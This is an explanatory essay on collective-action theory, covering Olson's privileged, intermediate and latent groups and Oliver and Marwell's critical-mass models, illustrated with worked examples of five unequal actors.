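# Critical mass among a few unequal actors: when a handful of firms or states can carry or block a collective good

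## Collective goods and what changes when the actors are few

A collective good is a benefit that reaches every member of a group, whether or not that member contributed to it. Street lighting and clean air are examples. Many such goods need small contributions from thousands or millions of people. Others depend on a handful of firms or states of very unequal size, such as the producers of an industrial chemical, the members of a military alliance or the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. In a group like that, a single large actor can sometimes supply the good for everyone or prevent anyone from having it.

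Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied how groups obtain collective goods or fail to, and many use the idea of a critical mass. In physics, the phrase means the amount of radioactive material needed for a fission explosion. Activists borrowed it for the number of supporters a movement needs before it takes off. *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Pamela Oliver, Gerald Marwell and Ruy Teixeira, 1985) defines it more narrowly as the small segment of a group whose members make big contributions while most of the others do little or nothing. This definition depends on which people contribute rather than on how many join.

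### The good, and the temptation to let others pay

The usual definition of a collective good goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A good is collective for a group if, once one member has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the rest. Exclusion may be physically possible but still infeasible because it would cost more than it is worth. The same good can also be collective for one group and private for another. In Olson's example, a parade is a collective good for people who live in tall buildings along the route, since they can all see it for free, but a private good for people who can see it only from a paid seat in the stands. A collective good can also harm people outside the group, as when a tariff benefits the industry that lobbied for it at the expense of its customers.

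Many economists add a second property, that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Clean air has both properties. Fish in the open sea have only the first, since nobody can easily keep boats away, but every fish one boat catches is gone for the others. Olson's definition requires only the first property, so it also covers the high price a cartel maintains, which benefits every seller in the market even though sales at that price are limited.

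A neighbour who watches the street's fireworks from his balcony without contributing to the collection is free riding, because he enjoys a collective good and leaves its cost to others. Garrett Cullity (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, gives three conditions under which the temptation to free ride becomes a problem for the group. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing probably costs a member more than he gets back from it, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. The neighbour can then reason that if the others pay, he will see the fireworks anyway, and if they don't, his own ten dollars will not produce a display. If enough neighbours reason this way, there are no fireworks. Cullity points out that the group then has a free rider problem even though nobody is free riding, since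 there is no display to watch.

Olson thought the temptation to free-ride was strong enough to outweigh patriotism. He observed that no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' loyalty.

Olson argued that a member of a large organisation has no reason to fear that the others will stop paying if he does, because the loss of one subscription makes no noticeable difference to any of them. This argument works only for large groups, as David Hume had seen in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners could hardly manage it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The meadow is the same kind of good in both cases, but Cullity's third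 condition no longer holds when there are only two owners.

### Interest, resources and participation thresholds

Members of a group differ in how much they want the good and in how much they can contribute to it. Interest, in this literature, means the value of the good to a particular member. Everyone wants clean air, but a person with emphysema wants it more, and in Olson's example the owner of a vast estate saves more from a cut in property taxes than the owner of a cottage. Resources are whatever a member could contribute, including money, time, skill and influence. Interest and resources need not go together. When a city plans to close a neighbourhood school, a couple with three children may have a lot at stake but no cash to spare, while the retired couple next door have savings and are only mildly concerned about the value of their house.

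Economists often treat resources as part of interest, arguing that anyone who stands to gain enough can borrow the money and hire the expertise. Oliver and colleagues treated the two separately because banks rarely lend to people who want to finance a protest. It is less clear how far their objection applies to large firms and governments, which can borrow or tax on a scale no homeowner can but cannot instantly buy a research staff or a chemical plant.

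Oliver and colleagues use the school closing as their running example. The neighbourhood has 1,000 homes, and each would lose $20,000 in value, for a total loss of $20 million. A lawyer will take the case to court and win for $100,000. If every home has a different owner, the group stands to gain two hundred times the cost, but no single owner would come out ahead by paying the lawyer alone, so quite possibly nobody pays anything. Now suppose that 50 of the homes are new ones that a developer is about to sell. The developer stands to lose $1 million, so it would be $900,000 better off paying the entire fee than letting the school close. The total at stake and the average loss per home are the same as before, but one member now has reason to pay the whole bill. (Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group.) Oliver and colleagues concluded that it is always misleading to treat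 an unequal group as an equal one by looking only at what the group as a whole would gain.

Another line of work starts from the observation that people watch each other. Someone in a concert audience may be willing to stand and applaud only once a dozen others are standing. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must make a decision before that person makes it too. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. In a crowd, each person who joins can lead another to join, and the distribution of thresholds can be used to calculate how many people end up taking part.

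A participation threshold is the number of people who must act before someone joins in, regardless of who those people are. Their identity hardly matters in a concert hall, where one stranger standing up is much like another. Oliver and colleagues made what they regarded as the same assumption as Granovetter, that people take account of what others have already done, but in their model people look at how much others have contributed. The number of contributors and the amount contributed carry the same information when contributions are equal, but not when one participant contributes fifty times as much as the next.

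### Few and unequal

When the actors are few, everybody knows who they are and can estimate what each has to gain. Others can then approach a particular actor or wait to see what it does, which nobody can do with an individual subscriber to a charity that has hundreds of them.

When the actors are few, they also notice one another's choices. Olson considered a fairly small organisation in which one member stops paying. Costs for the rest rise noticeably, so they may stop too, and then the good disappears. The first member can foresee this and may decide to keep paying, but may also stop anyway, since the others can foresee it too and each would prefer that someone else pay. Olson could find no general solution and called the outcome indeterminate, which is probably the right answer at that level of generality. He was more definite about large groups, predicting that they would not provide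 the good without compulsion or some private reward.

Finally, a single actor among the few may decide the outcome alone. Olson illustrates this with price-setting. In a market where a 1 percent cut in total output raises the price by 4 percent, a firm with a quarter of the market can bring about that rise by cutting its own output by 4 percent. Production costs aside, it roughly breaks even. A firm with 1 percent of the market would have to shut down to have the same effect. Both firms want the higher price, but only the larger one has reason to consider cutting output to get it.

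This analysis can apply to large groups as well as small ones. Olson argued that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests, but Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, replied that the effect of size depends on costs. If the good costs about the same however many people share it, a larger group has more resources and is more likely to contain a few members with both great interest and great means. Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, a review of the field, found that Olson and his critics agree that what matters is whether an individual can make a noticeable difference to the supply of the good. The neighbourhood with the developer therefore counts as a case of few and unequal actors despite its 951 owners, because one of them can decide the outcome, while a club of ten equal members does not count if their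 individual subscriptions make little difference to the supply.

### Five unequal actors

A small example helps compare these ideas. Five actors, A to E, would all gain from a collective good worth 100 in total, in any currency, but some would gain much more than others.

| Actor | Gain from the good | Benefit share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45% |
| B | 25 | 25% |
| C | 15 | 15% |
| D | 10 | 10% |
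| E | 5 | 5% |

The benefit share is the fraction of the group's total gain that goes to one actor. It measures the actor's interest in the good, not its resources, so A might be rich or nearly bankrupt. If contributions cover the good's full cost, each actor receives the gain in the table, even if it paid nothing. If contributions fall short at all, nobody receives anything. The cost can be any figure below 100, because above that it would exceed the five actors' combined gain.

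This example is simplified. Most real goods come in degrees, and real actors are seldom sure of their own gain, let alone everyone else's. But the gains in the example are already unequal enough to make the average misleading, since the mean is 20 and none of the five actors gains 20.

If three of the five have joined, their combined share of the 100 at stake depends on which three they are. A, B and C account for 85, while C, D and E account for 30. The same difficulty arises if D has a threshold of two, meaning that it joins once two others have. Those two could be A and B, who together stand to gain 70, or C and E, who stand to gain 20, and D would probably not find the two situations equally encouraging. Even when it matters more who has joined than how many, reasoning from the number might still work in some cases. If the good requires all five, for instance, the count and the list of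 names contain the same information.

### Four kinds of evidence

Formal theory can show what follows from a given set of gains, costs and rules, and which assumption produces a result, but not whether that assumption is true. Oliver's remark that a model yields a group-size effect only if the theorist puts one in applies widely to other effects. In their 1985 paper, Oliver and colleagues assumed that all members know what everyone has contributed and what a further contribution would achieve, and they admitted that this is often unrealistic. It may be more realistic for five actors who watch each other closely, though rivals also have reasons to hide things. As of 1993, Oliver could find empirical tests of predictions only for the simplest models of individual decisions.

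Experiments let a researcher assign interests and resources and then vary one thing at a time. They have already corrected the bleakest version of the theory, in which everyone free rides. In a series of experiments that Oliver reviews, Marwell and Ames generally found free riding at about 50 percent, and more of it when subjects believed they were in larger groups. But the subjects were individual people, and Cullity counts the dislike of looking like a sucker and concern for what others think among the influences on whether people contribute. Laboratory experiments can't settle whether a cabinet or a board of directors feels these pressures to the same degree.

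Records of what alliance members spent or what cartel members produced cover real stakes and many cases. They can show whether the largest members carry more than their share, but it is harder to explain why. A large member usually has both more interest and more resources, and the records show the same zero whatever a member's reason for not contributing. Oliver describes a survey by Walsh and Warland of people who had an opinion on restarting the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor but had joined neither side's organisations. Few were deliberately leaving the work to others. Most criticised the organisations, had no time, or said that nobody had asked them.

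Case histories can provide details that the table leaves out, such as who moved first, what the others knew by then, and what reasons people gave at the time. Oliver and colleagues compare two episodes of the American civil rights movement. The legal staff of the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organisation, won the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools with a few willing complainants, while the Montgomery bus boycott depended on mass participation. A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens, but it can't show how often it happens. Historians also have no record of what the others would have done if the first actor had stayed out.

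## Olson's theory: one member who gains enough to pay alone

The developer who would pay the whole legal fee to save a school illustrates a general rule that Olson derived in the first chapter of *The Logic of Collective Action*. He began with a single member deciding whether to buy the good for everyone. If the good costs C and is worth v to that member, the member gains v − C by buying it, and so has a reason to buy whenever v is greater than C. Someone buying a bicycle makes the same comparison, but a collective good also goes to the other members of the group.

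Now let V be the gain of all the members together, and let F be the member's benefit share, v/V. Dividing both sides of v > C by V gives the condition

F > C/V

A group will presumably get the good if some member's share of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by that gain. Olson admitted that he could have simply compared the member's own gain with the cost. He included the group's gain to compare groups of different sizes, since a member's share tends to shrink as others join.

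Suppose the good in the five-actor example costs 40. The group's gain is 100, so C/V is 0.40, and only A, with a share of 0.45, meets the condition. A pays the 40 and ends up 5 better off. B, C, D and E get their 25, 15, 10 and 5 without paying. If the same total gain were spread equally, at 20 each, nobody would pay alone. If the cost rose to 46, A would have no reason to pay alone, even though the group would still gain 54 after the cost.

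Olson's comparison of large and small firms that could cut output to raise the price follows the same rule. Let E be the elasticity of demand, so that the industry must sell E percent less to raise the price by 1 percent. A firm that makes the whole cut itself loses sales equal to E percent of the industry's output and earns 1 percent more on its own share. Production costs aside, the cut pays only if the firm's share of the market is at least E. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, E would have to be 1/1000 or less. Olson noted that Augustin Cournot had reached the same result for competing producers in the nineteenth century.

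### How much the largest member buys

Most goods can be supplied in different amounts, so a member must also decide how much to buy. Suppose the five actors' good comes in ten equal units. Each unit gives an actor a tenth of its total gain, so a unit is worth 4.5 to A, 2.5 to B, 1.5 to C, 1 to D and 0.5 to E, or 10 to the group. The first unit costs 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10 for the tenth.

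A buys four units. The fourth costs 4 and is worth 4.5 to A, but the fifth costs 5. For the group as a whole, every unit up to the ninth is worth more than it costs, and the tenth breaks even. In Olson's notation, where T is the amount of the good, a member acting alone stops at the point where

F × dV/dT = dC/dT

dV/dT is the rate at which the group's gain rises as the amount of the good increases, and dC/dT is the rate at which the cost rises. The best amount for the group is where dV/dT = dC/dT, without the F. Since F is less than 1, the member provides less than this amount, and the smaller the largest member's share, the less it provides.

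The others do not make up the shortfall, because the fifth unit costs 5 whoever buys it and is worth only 2.5 to B. It is worth 7 to A and B together, but without an agreement between them, neither buys it.

The total cost, rather than the cost of the last unit, determines whether A buys anything. A's four units cost 10 and are worth 18 to A. If the group also needed 9 to get started, perhaps for an office and a lawyer, the total would rise to 19 and A would buy nothing. The group would lose a possible net gain of 36. Olson expected significant start-up costs in virtually all cases.

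Olson found that voluntary contributors would reach the group's best amount only if each member paid the same fraction of every additional unit's cost as it received of that unit's benefit. Under any other division, someone pays a larger fraction than it receives and wants to stop early. If the five actors split the cost equally, for example, E would have to pay 0.60 towards a third unit that is worth 0.50 to it. He saw the same problem in farm tenancies. A tenant who keeps half the crop but pays for all the fertilizer stops buying it once an extra bag costs more than half of what it adds to the harvest.

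The table compares each actor's net gain in two cases. In the first, A buys four units alone. In the second, all five actors buy ten units together and divide the cost in Olson's way. Neither case includes a start-up cost.

| Actor | A buys four units alone | All buy ten units, sharing cost in proportion to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20.25 |
| B | 10 | 11.25 |
| C | 6 | 6.75 |
| D | 4 | 4.50 |
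| E | 2 | 2.25 |
| Group | 30 | 45 |

Everyone does better under the agreement, but A gets 12.25 of the extra 15. B would have to pay 13.75 to end up 1.25 better off, so it has little reason to press for one.

### "Exploitation" of the great by the small

When A buys alone, it pays the entire cost, receives 45 percent of the benefit and ends up with a smaller net gain than B. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He meant only that sacrifices were out of proportion to benefits, and he regretted the word's moral overtones. He thought the tendency might help explain why large countries appeared to bear more than their share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. He and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later tested the idea on alliances.

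A could try to bargain with the others to share the cost, but Olson doubted that it would gain much. No bargain can get much from a small member (E will never pay more than 5), so bargaining may not be worth A's trouble. He also argued that a large member can't credibly threaten to cut back, because it would suffer more than the others from having less of the good. This second argument is weaker, since it leaves out the money that the large member would save. When the whole good costs 40, A loses only 5 on balance by refusing to pay, whereas B loses 25. B may still doubt that A would give up even 5, but A's bargaining position is probably better than Olson suggested.

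The prediction that A pays for everything also rests on a simplification, as Olson acknowledged. A member that has spent heavily on the good has less money left and values what remains more. The others got the good free, so they are in effect richer and may want to buy more of it. Both effects shift part of the burden back onto the smaller members.

The theory also depends on what "great" means. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, describe the usual version as one in which the rich bear the cost for the poor. Because this version has empirical exceptions, they derived two others, based on differences in contributors' preferences for the good or in how productive they are at providing it. The F in Olson's condition measures how much a member gains, so a rich member with little to gain would not pay. A member with a lot to gain might not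 have the money.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classified groups by what a single member has reason to do and by whether the others would notice. Like the neighbourhood with the developer, the five actors are a privileged group as long as the good costs less than 45. Such a group can get the good without an organisation or even an agreement, although its members might still want one to spread the cost or buy more.

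In an intermediate group, nobody gains enough to pay alone, but each member's conduct noticeably affects others. The five actors are in this position when the cost is between 45 and 100, and they then need at least a tacit understanding to provide the good. In a latent group, such as a very large trade union, no member's contribution noticeably affects any other member. Such a group needs compulsion or private rewards, which Olson called selective incentives because they depend on whether the individual has contributed.

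Olson called the outcome in intermediate groups indeterminate. Suppose the good costs 60. If nobody else is paying, A would lose 15 by buying it alone, so the group can remain without it indefinitely. But if B has put in 20, A gains 5 by adding the other 40. Neither then wants to withdraw, because the good would disappear. The same is true if B pays 16 and A pays 44, or if B pays 24 and A pays 36. The good's total cost and its value to each member are the same in all these cases, including the one in which nobody pays, so they don't determine which will occur. Olson compared the situation to oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each has to guess how the others will respond. He thought game theory might help with such problems.

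A and B would also like C, D and E to contribute, and Olson expected the members of a paying subgroup to go on bargaining with the rest. In an appendix to the 1971 edition, he explained why this could leave even a small group with too little of the good, or none. Bargaining takes time, and the members do without the good while they bargain. Someone who threatens never to take part may have to carry out the threat to be believed. If circumstances change, the bargaining may have to start again. A leader whom the others trust or fear can sometimes shorten the bargaining by proposing a division of the cost, and may be able to keep part of the gain as a reward.

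Bargaining can make a privileged group fail too, which is why Olson wrote only of a presumption that it would get the good. If the good costs 4, each of the five actors would gain by paying for it alone, but each may refuse because it expects another to pay. Olson thought it unlikely that they would all keep making this mistake forever. That is reasonable if the good can wait, but if there is a deadline, a temporary mistake may be enough to lose it.

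The condition also does not determine who pays when more than one member could. At a cost of 20, both A and B have a reason to buy the good if the other won't. If B, the smaller member, gives in first and buys it, A gets 45 without paying.

### Group size and group type

Olson claimed that larger groups do less for their common interests, and some of the evidence he cited compared groups by size. John James had found that, in a range of institutions, committees and other subgroups that took action tended to be smaller than those that didn't. In a large bank, those that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others 14. The bank's secretary explained that committees should be small when action is expected and relatively large when the aim is to collect opinions, so the bank may have given tasks that required action to small committees. In any case, headcounts can't show whether any member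 stood to gain enough to act alone.

In *Collective Action* (1982), the political scientist Russell Hardin objected to this emphasis on size. Oliver and Marwell quote him as summarising Olson's conclusion as "large groups will fail; small groups may succeed". According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, he argued that Olson had conflated two ways of classifying groups, as privileged or latent and as small, intermediate or large. The two often coincide, but logically they need not. Hardin thought the important number was k, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain by providing the good alone. A group is privileged if k is 1, and intermediate if k is only slightly larger. The neighbourhood with the developer is privileged despite its 951 owners, because its k is 1.

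Olson anticipated part of Hardin's objection. He wrote that the outcome did not, strictly speaking, depend only on the number of members, and that success was more likely if their interests were very unequal or the good was extremely valuable relative to its cost. He also refused to define small groups as those that can supply themselves, because that would make his claim about size true by definition. He offered it as an empirical generalisation that the goods large groups want usually cost more than any one member would gain. Hardin's objection therefore weakens the general claim about size, and the case for inferring a group's type from its number of members, but it does not affect the condition F > C/V.

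Olson and Hardin differ over intermediate groups because Olson looked at whether members notice one another and Hardin at how many are needed. When the good costs 60, k is 2, and A and B are the only pair that can gain by paying for it. When it costs 90, k is 4, and A, B, C and D have a surplus of only 5 to share. The five actors can watch each other equally well in both cases, so Olson would put the two cases in the same category, although the second agreement looks much harder to reach.

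Such a subgroup may still not act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its members face a collective action problem of their own, and that they can't punish free riders outside the subgroup by withholding the good without harming themselves.

The economists Esteban and Ray also challenged the claim about size in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The prize can be public within the winning group, like a tariff that helps every producer in an industry, or private, like money that the winners divide equally, or a mixture of the two. Each member decides how much effort to contribute by weighing a better chance of winning against the burden of contributing.

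The result depends on how quickly the cost of an extra unit of effort rises. Suppose it rises in proportion to the effort already made, and the prize is a fixed sum of money. If a group doubles in size, each member's share of the prize is halved and so is each member's effort, which leaves the group's total effort unchanged. If the cost rises any faster than this, the larger group is more likely to win. With a public prize, the larger group is more likely to win even if the cost rises much more slowly. Esteban and Ray concluded that total effort always falls with group size only if the cost of an extra unit doesn't rise at all, or if the prize is purely private and the cost rises slowly.

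A higher chance of winning doesn't necessarily make a group's members better off. When the prize is purely private, each member of a larger group can expect less than a member of a smaller one, even if the larger group wins more often, but each can expect more when the prize is purely public.

Esteban and Ray thought rising costs were the normal case. A volunteer has only 24 hours in a day, and people who can't borrow have to give up increasingly important things as they contribute more money. The assumption is less secure for many large firms and governments, which are more likely than volunteers to pay in money and borrow easily. The model also treats all group members as identical and deliberately excludes anyone willing to supply the necessary contributions alone. So it is a strong objection to general claims about large and small groups, but it doesn't bear on whether an actor like A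 will pay.

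## Critical-mass theory: unequal interest and resources

Olson's condition shows whether one member would contribute alone, but not how that contribution affects the others' willingness to contribute. They may become less willing if the first contribution has covered the most useful part of the work, or more willing if it has covered high start-up costs. Oliver and colleagues built their 1985 model around this difference. The direction of the effect depends largely on the production function, which relates total contributions to the amount of the good or the chance of getting it.

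Oliver and colleagues illustrate two types of production function with phone calls to city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives the hole a 40 percent chance of repair, the second raises the chance to 70 percent and the third to 80, but the sixth brings it only to 90. This production function is decelerating, because each further call adds less than the one before. In a poor area with little political influence, the function is accelerating. The first 20 calls give a 1 percent chance and the next 20 raise it to 10 percent, but another 20 worry the officials and raise it to 90 percent. Economists usually assume an S-shaped curve that accelerates at first and decelerates later, and Oliver and colleagues treat their two types as opposite extremes of this curve.

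### The decision to contribute

In the model, fully informed members decide one at a time, and each contributes if doing so is immediately profitable. The good is all or nothing, like the neighbourhood school that either closes or stays open, so contributions buy a probability P of getting it. If the good is worth V to a member and each unit of contribution costs k, the net payoff from contributing r units when nobody else has paid is

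N(r) = V P(r) − k r

This payoff reaches a peak or a low point where its rate of change is zero, which happens when

P′(r) = k/V

P′(r) is the slope of the production function, or the increase in probability from one more unit. When the units are dollars, k is 1. A homeowner who would lose $20,000 if the school closed gains from giving another $100 only if it raises the chance of saving the school by more than 0.5 percentage points. For the developer, who would lose $1 million, the same $100 needs to raise the chance by more than only 0.01 percentage points.

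If every dollar adds the same amount, people can decide whether to give without considering what others have given. The full legal case costs $100,000, so $100 always buys a tenth of a percentage point, which is enough for the developer but not for the homeowner. Oliver and colleagues thought such linear production functions were uncommon in collective action.

On a decelerating curve, the slope is steepest at the start, and the most profitable contribution is the point where the slope has fallen to k/V. On an accelerating curve, the point where the slope equals k/V is the least profitable contribution, because every dollar up to that point returns less than a dollar, and later dollars must first make up for those losses. If the curve is decelerating, a corporation that owned all 1,000 homes might spend $15,000 and settle for a good chance of success. If the curve is accelerating, it would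 do best to pay the whole $100,000.

To see why this matters in a small group, suppose that the five actors contribute in instalments of 10 and that a total of 40 makes their good certain. The table shows two production functions with the same four steps in opposite orders, a pairing that Oliver and colleagues also used in their simulations. The interest needed to justify each instalment is 10 divided by the rise in probability it produces.

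| Instalment | Decelerating: chance of the good | Interest needed | Accelerating: chance of the good | Interest needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 60% | 16.7 | 5% | 200 |
| Second 10 | 80% | 50 | 20% | 66.7 |
| Third 10 | 95% | 66.7 | 40% | 50 |
| Fourth 10 | 100% | 200 | 100% | 16.7 |

A gains 45 from the good and B gains 25. On both curves, A or B would pay alone only for the instalment that adds 60 percentage points, and C, D and E wouldn't pay for any. On the decelerating curve that instalment comes first, so A or B can buy it and give the group a 60 percent chance of getting the good. On the accelerating curve it comes last, and actors who consider one instalment at a time never reach it. A would still gain by paying all 40 at once, if it has 40 to spend.

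### Decelerating goods: surplus and the order effect

A decelerating good is easy to start, and often more members are willing to start it than the group needs. Oliver and colleagues call this a surplus. In their example, paying a lawyer a $10,000 retainer gives the school a 90 percent chance of staying open, and another $10,000 raises the chance only to 92 percent. An owner gains by paying the first $10,000 if the school is worth more than $11,111 to him (10,000 divided by 0.9). He gains by paying the second only if the school is worth more than $500,000 to him (10,000 divided by 0.02).

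They assumed that the owners' losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of $20,000 and a standard deviation of $27,000. About 630 of the 1,000 owners would then be willing to contribute to the first $10,000, and none to the second. If each of the 630 has $2,000 to spare, $1.26 million is available for the first $10,000. The 630 is only illustrative, because the distribution also gives about 230 owners a negative loss, which is impossible in the model. The developer, however, would be willing to pay the second $10,000, because with $1 million at stake he values an extra two percentage points at $20,000.

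Surplus creates a different problem from Olson's dilemma. Contributing is now worthwhile if nobody else will do it, so each willing member has a reason to wait and to understate his interest. Economists generally predict that nobody will contribute. Oliver and colleagues were less pessimistic, because a larger pool of willing people can offset each person's reluctance. They expected the most interested members to contribute in most cases, partly because everyone else expects it of them, and they noted that people in neighbourhood organisations often take turns. A pool of only two, A and B, offsets less of this reluctance, but each of them also knows exactly whom it is waiting for.

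If the curve is less steep at the start, there may be no surplus, and the order of contributions matters. Members with little interest will contribute only early on, when returns are high, while the most interested would contribute at any stage. The group therefore collects the most if the least interested go first. In practice, the most interested are more likely to go first. They provide the basics, run out of resources, and leave the later work to members who don't think it is worth contributing to. In the simulations, this order reduced total contributions by as much as 20 to 30 percent.

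Oliver and colleagues describe a sociology department whose researchers use their grants to buy software for a shared computer. Everyone needs a word processor, but only the heavy users would pay for specialised programs. If the heavy users buy the word processor, they have less left for the programs, and their colleagues spend their own grants on something else. The heavy users would do better to wait until the others had paid for the basics, but their interest is usually too obvious for that to work. A large donor can avoid this problem by promising to match other people's gifts. The order effect gives a second explanation for Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small, but it applies only when returns are falling and there is no large surplus.

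### Accelerating goods: start-up costs and the critical mass

On an accelerating curve, a group of equals with small resources does nothing. Each member starts on the flat part of the curve, where a contribution achieves almost nothing, so nobody has a reason to go first. Collective action needs a critical mass of members with enough interest and resources to make the first contributions despite the low return. Their contributions make it worthwhile for less interested members to contribute, and each further contribution makes the next more worthwhile.

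If others have already contributed C, the smallest interest that justifies contributing another r is (with k equal to 1)

M = r / [P(C + r) − P(C)]

On an accelerating curve, M falls as C rises, which is why participation can spread. M also falls as r rises, so a large contribution can be worthwhile when a small one is not. A rich member with moderate interest may therefore gain by contributing when a poorer member with more interest would not. This result holds even if the rich miss a dollar as much as anyone else does, whereas economists usually explain their generosity by saying that they miss the money less.

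Oliver and colleagues describe a homeowner, Jones, who would lose $30,000 if the school closed and has $10,000 to contribute. On one of their accelerating curves, his $10,000 raises the chance of saving the school by 1.56 percentage points. That increase is worth $468 to him, so contributing alone would leave him $9,532 worse off. Paying alone would make sense only if he stood to lose at least $641,026 from the closure. But if he knows that his contribution will lead others to pay the remaining $90,000, he can expect a net gain of $20,000. They call this effect indirect production, the part of the good that a contributor obtains by changing what others contribute.

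In a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes, Jones would have to work out how each owner will respond to him and to every other owner. Oliver and colleagues found these calculations too complex to model and doubted that even an ideally rational person would attempt them. They thought people might instead rely on a general expectation that setting a good example prompts others to act.

Five actors who know each other's gains could come much closer to doing the full calculation. Suppose A has only 30 to spend. On the accelerating curve in the table, 30 buys a 40 percent chance, worth 18 to A, so A would not pay it if no one else then contributed. But the last 10 would then be worth 15 to B. If A expects B to pay it, A spends 30 and gets 45. Foreseeing each other's moves can also lead actors to hold back. If A had 40, B would know that A stood to gain a net 17 by paying the last 10 itself, and B might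 wait.

An all-or-none contract removes some of this guesswork. Each party promises a fixed sum, and everyone gets their money back if anyone fails to pay by the deadline. Each party can then compare its own payment with what all the payments would achieve. If the contract covers the full $100,000, Jones gains from joining if the school is worth more than $10,000 to him. If it covers only $80,000, which raises the chance of success by 56 percentage points, he needs an interest of $17,857, and his actual interest of $30,000 is still enough.

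Someone has to draw up and enforce contracts, and the 1985 model leaves out those costs. Oliver and colleagues pointed out that some contracts are only implicit. Workers on an unofficial strike, for example, can go back if too few others have walked out. A firm that contributes by closing a plant or publishing its research can't reverse that as easily, so it may need a more formal guarantee.

### When inequality helps

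The 1985 simulations used groups of 1,000 people and varied how interest and resources were spread around a given average. Unequal interest mattered on both accelerating and decelerating curves. Unequal resources mattered much more on accelerating curves, where a large contribution can get past the flat beginning. On decelerating curves, spreading the same resources more unequally did not change the average total contribution, although it could double the variance.

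On decelerating curves, groups whose most interested members were also the richest contributed two to three times as much as groups with equal resources. On accelerating curves, the first contributor might need several hundred times as much interest as on a decelerating one, so it helps a group if its most interested member is also rich.

### Why a larger group may need fewer contributors

Oliver and Marwell use the same reasoning in their reply to Olson on group size. Their reply applies to goods whose cost doesn't rise with the number of beneficiaries, a property economists call jointness of supply. Suppose one computer user in a hundred has both the interest and the grant money to connect a whole installation to an international network. An installation with 10 users has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person. With 100 users the chance is about 60 percent, and with 1,000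 it is close to certain.

Larger groups may also need fewer contributors, which is the paradox in the title of Oliver and Marwell's paper. If a software package costs $125 and every user will give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy it, whatever the size of the group. Oliver and Marwell then kept the average at $5 but let most users give a little less and a few give much more. Buying the package then took only 15 contributors in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more unusually generous people.

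This argument is about drawing more people from a varied population, which is not possible with a set of five chemical producers, but a narrower version still applies. If 20 more actors who gain 1 each joined A to E, A's share of the benefit would fall from 45 to 37.5 percent, but A would still gain by paying the whole 40, unless the newcomers made the good more expensive to supply.

Oliver and Marwell also concluded that it doesn't matter whether all the beneficiaries know each other, or whether most of them free ride, as long as the few large contributors can find each other and act together. Large contributors could have serious trouble finding each other in a big city, but wealthy people tend to know other wealthy people, and residents in the path of a planned expressway live near each other.

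### Organisers who reach the large contributors

*Social Networks and Collective Action* (Marwell, Oliver and Prahl, 1988) models how large contributors come together. Its example is a group of 400 city employees who live outside the city and face a new rule requiring them to move into it. An organiser can campaign for an exemption by contacting colleagues she already knows and offering them an all-or-none contract. Each contact uses some of her resources. She knows in advance what every colleague would contribute, so no organising drive in the model fails.

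They simulated 2,794 such groups with a slightly accelerating production function. As expected, groups did better when members had more ties and when each contact cost less. They also did better when a few people held most of the ties, although the researchers had expected too much concentration to be harmful. They attributed this to what they called selectivity. An organiser who can afford only three contacts will choose the three largest potential contributors she knows, and the more people she knows, the more those three are likely to give. For the same reason, the cost of each contact mattered less when resources were unequal. Its standardised effect on total contributions weakened from −0.36 in the most equal groups to −0.18 in the most unequal.

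Inequality among the members made both complete failure and certain success more common. Groups in which everyone had the same interest and resources failed completely in 37 percent of cases and were certain to secure the good in 11 percent, compared with 50 and 19 percent for unequal groups. Inequality tends to help when the average member has too little to contribute. If a protest meeting takes three hours and everyone has two free, spreading that time unequally gives some people enough to attend, but if everyone has four, it leaves some with too little. The percentages depend on the ranges that Marwell and colleagues chose for their simulation, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

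Five actors who already know each other don't need a well-connected organiser to find A and B. An organiser can still benefit from being selective and approaching those two first, but this depends on knowing what each actor would contribute, which rivals may conceal. Marwell and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink as information got worse, and to disappear if organisers had to choose at random.

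### Critical mass is not a threshold

Oliver and Marwell's *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* examines the 223 journal citations the theory had received by 2001 to see how others had used it. Perhaps most of those who cited it understood the critical mass as a threshold, a number of early participants beyond which everyone else joins in. Oliver and Marwell objected that this describes only accelerating goods. On a decelerating curve, the early contributors provide the good, and the others then have less reason to contribute. The theory therefore predicts that A's first instalment on the decelerating curve won't bring in B, C and D.

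The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn clarified the contrast by linking production functions to well-known games. According to Oliver and Marwell's summary of his 1996 paper, accelerating functions produce assurance games, in which each player wants to contribute if the other does. Decelerating functions produce games of chicken, in which each player would rather the other contributed but will contribute if the other refuses. The prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing is best whatever the other player does, occurs with linear functions, in a fairly small part of the range.

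The choices facing A and B fit this pattern. The table below shows expected net gains. On the decelerating curve, each can pay 10 or nothing. On the accelerating curve, A can pay 30 or nothing and B can pay 10 or nothing, and neither can afford more.

| Who pays | Decelerating curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Only A | A 17, B 15 | A −12, B 10 |
| Only B | A 27, B 5 | A 2.25, B −8.75 |
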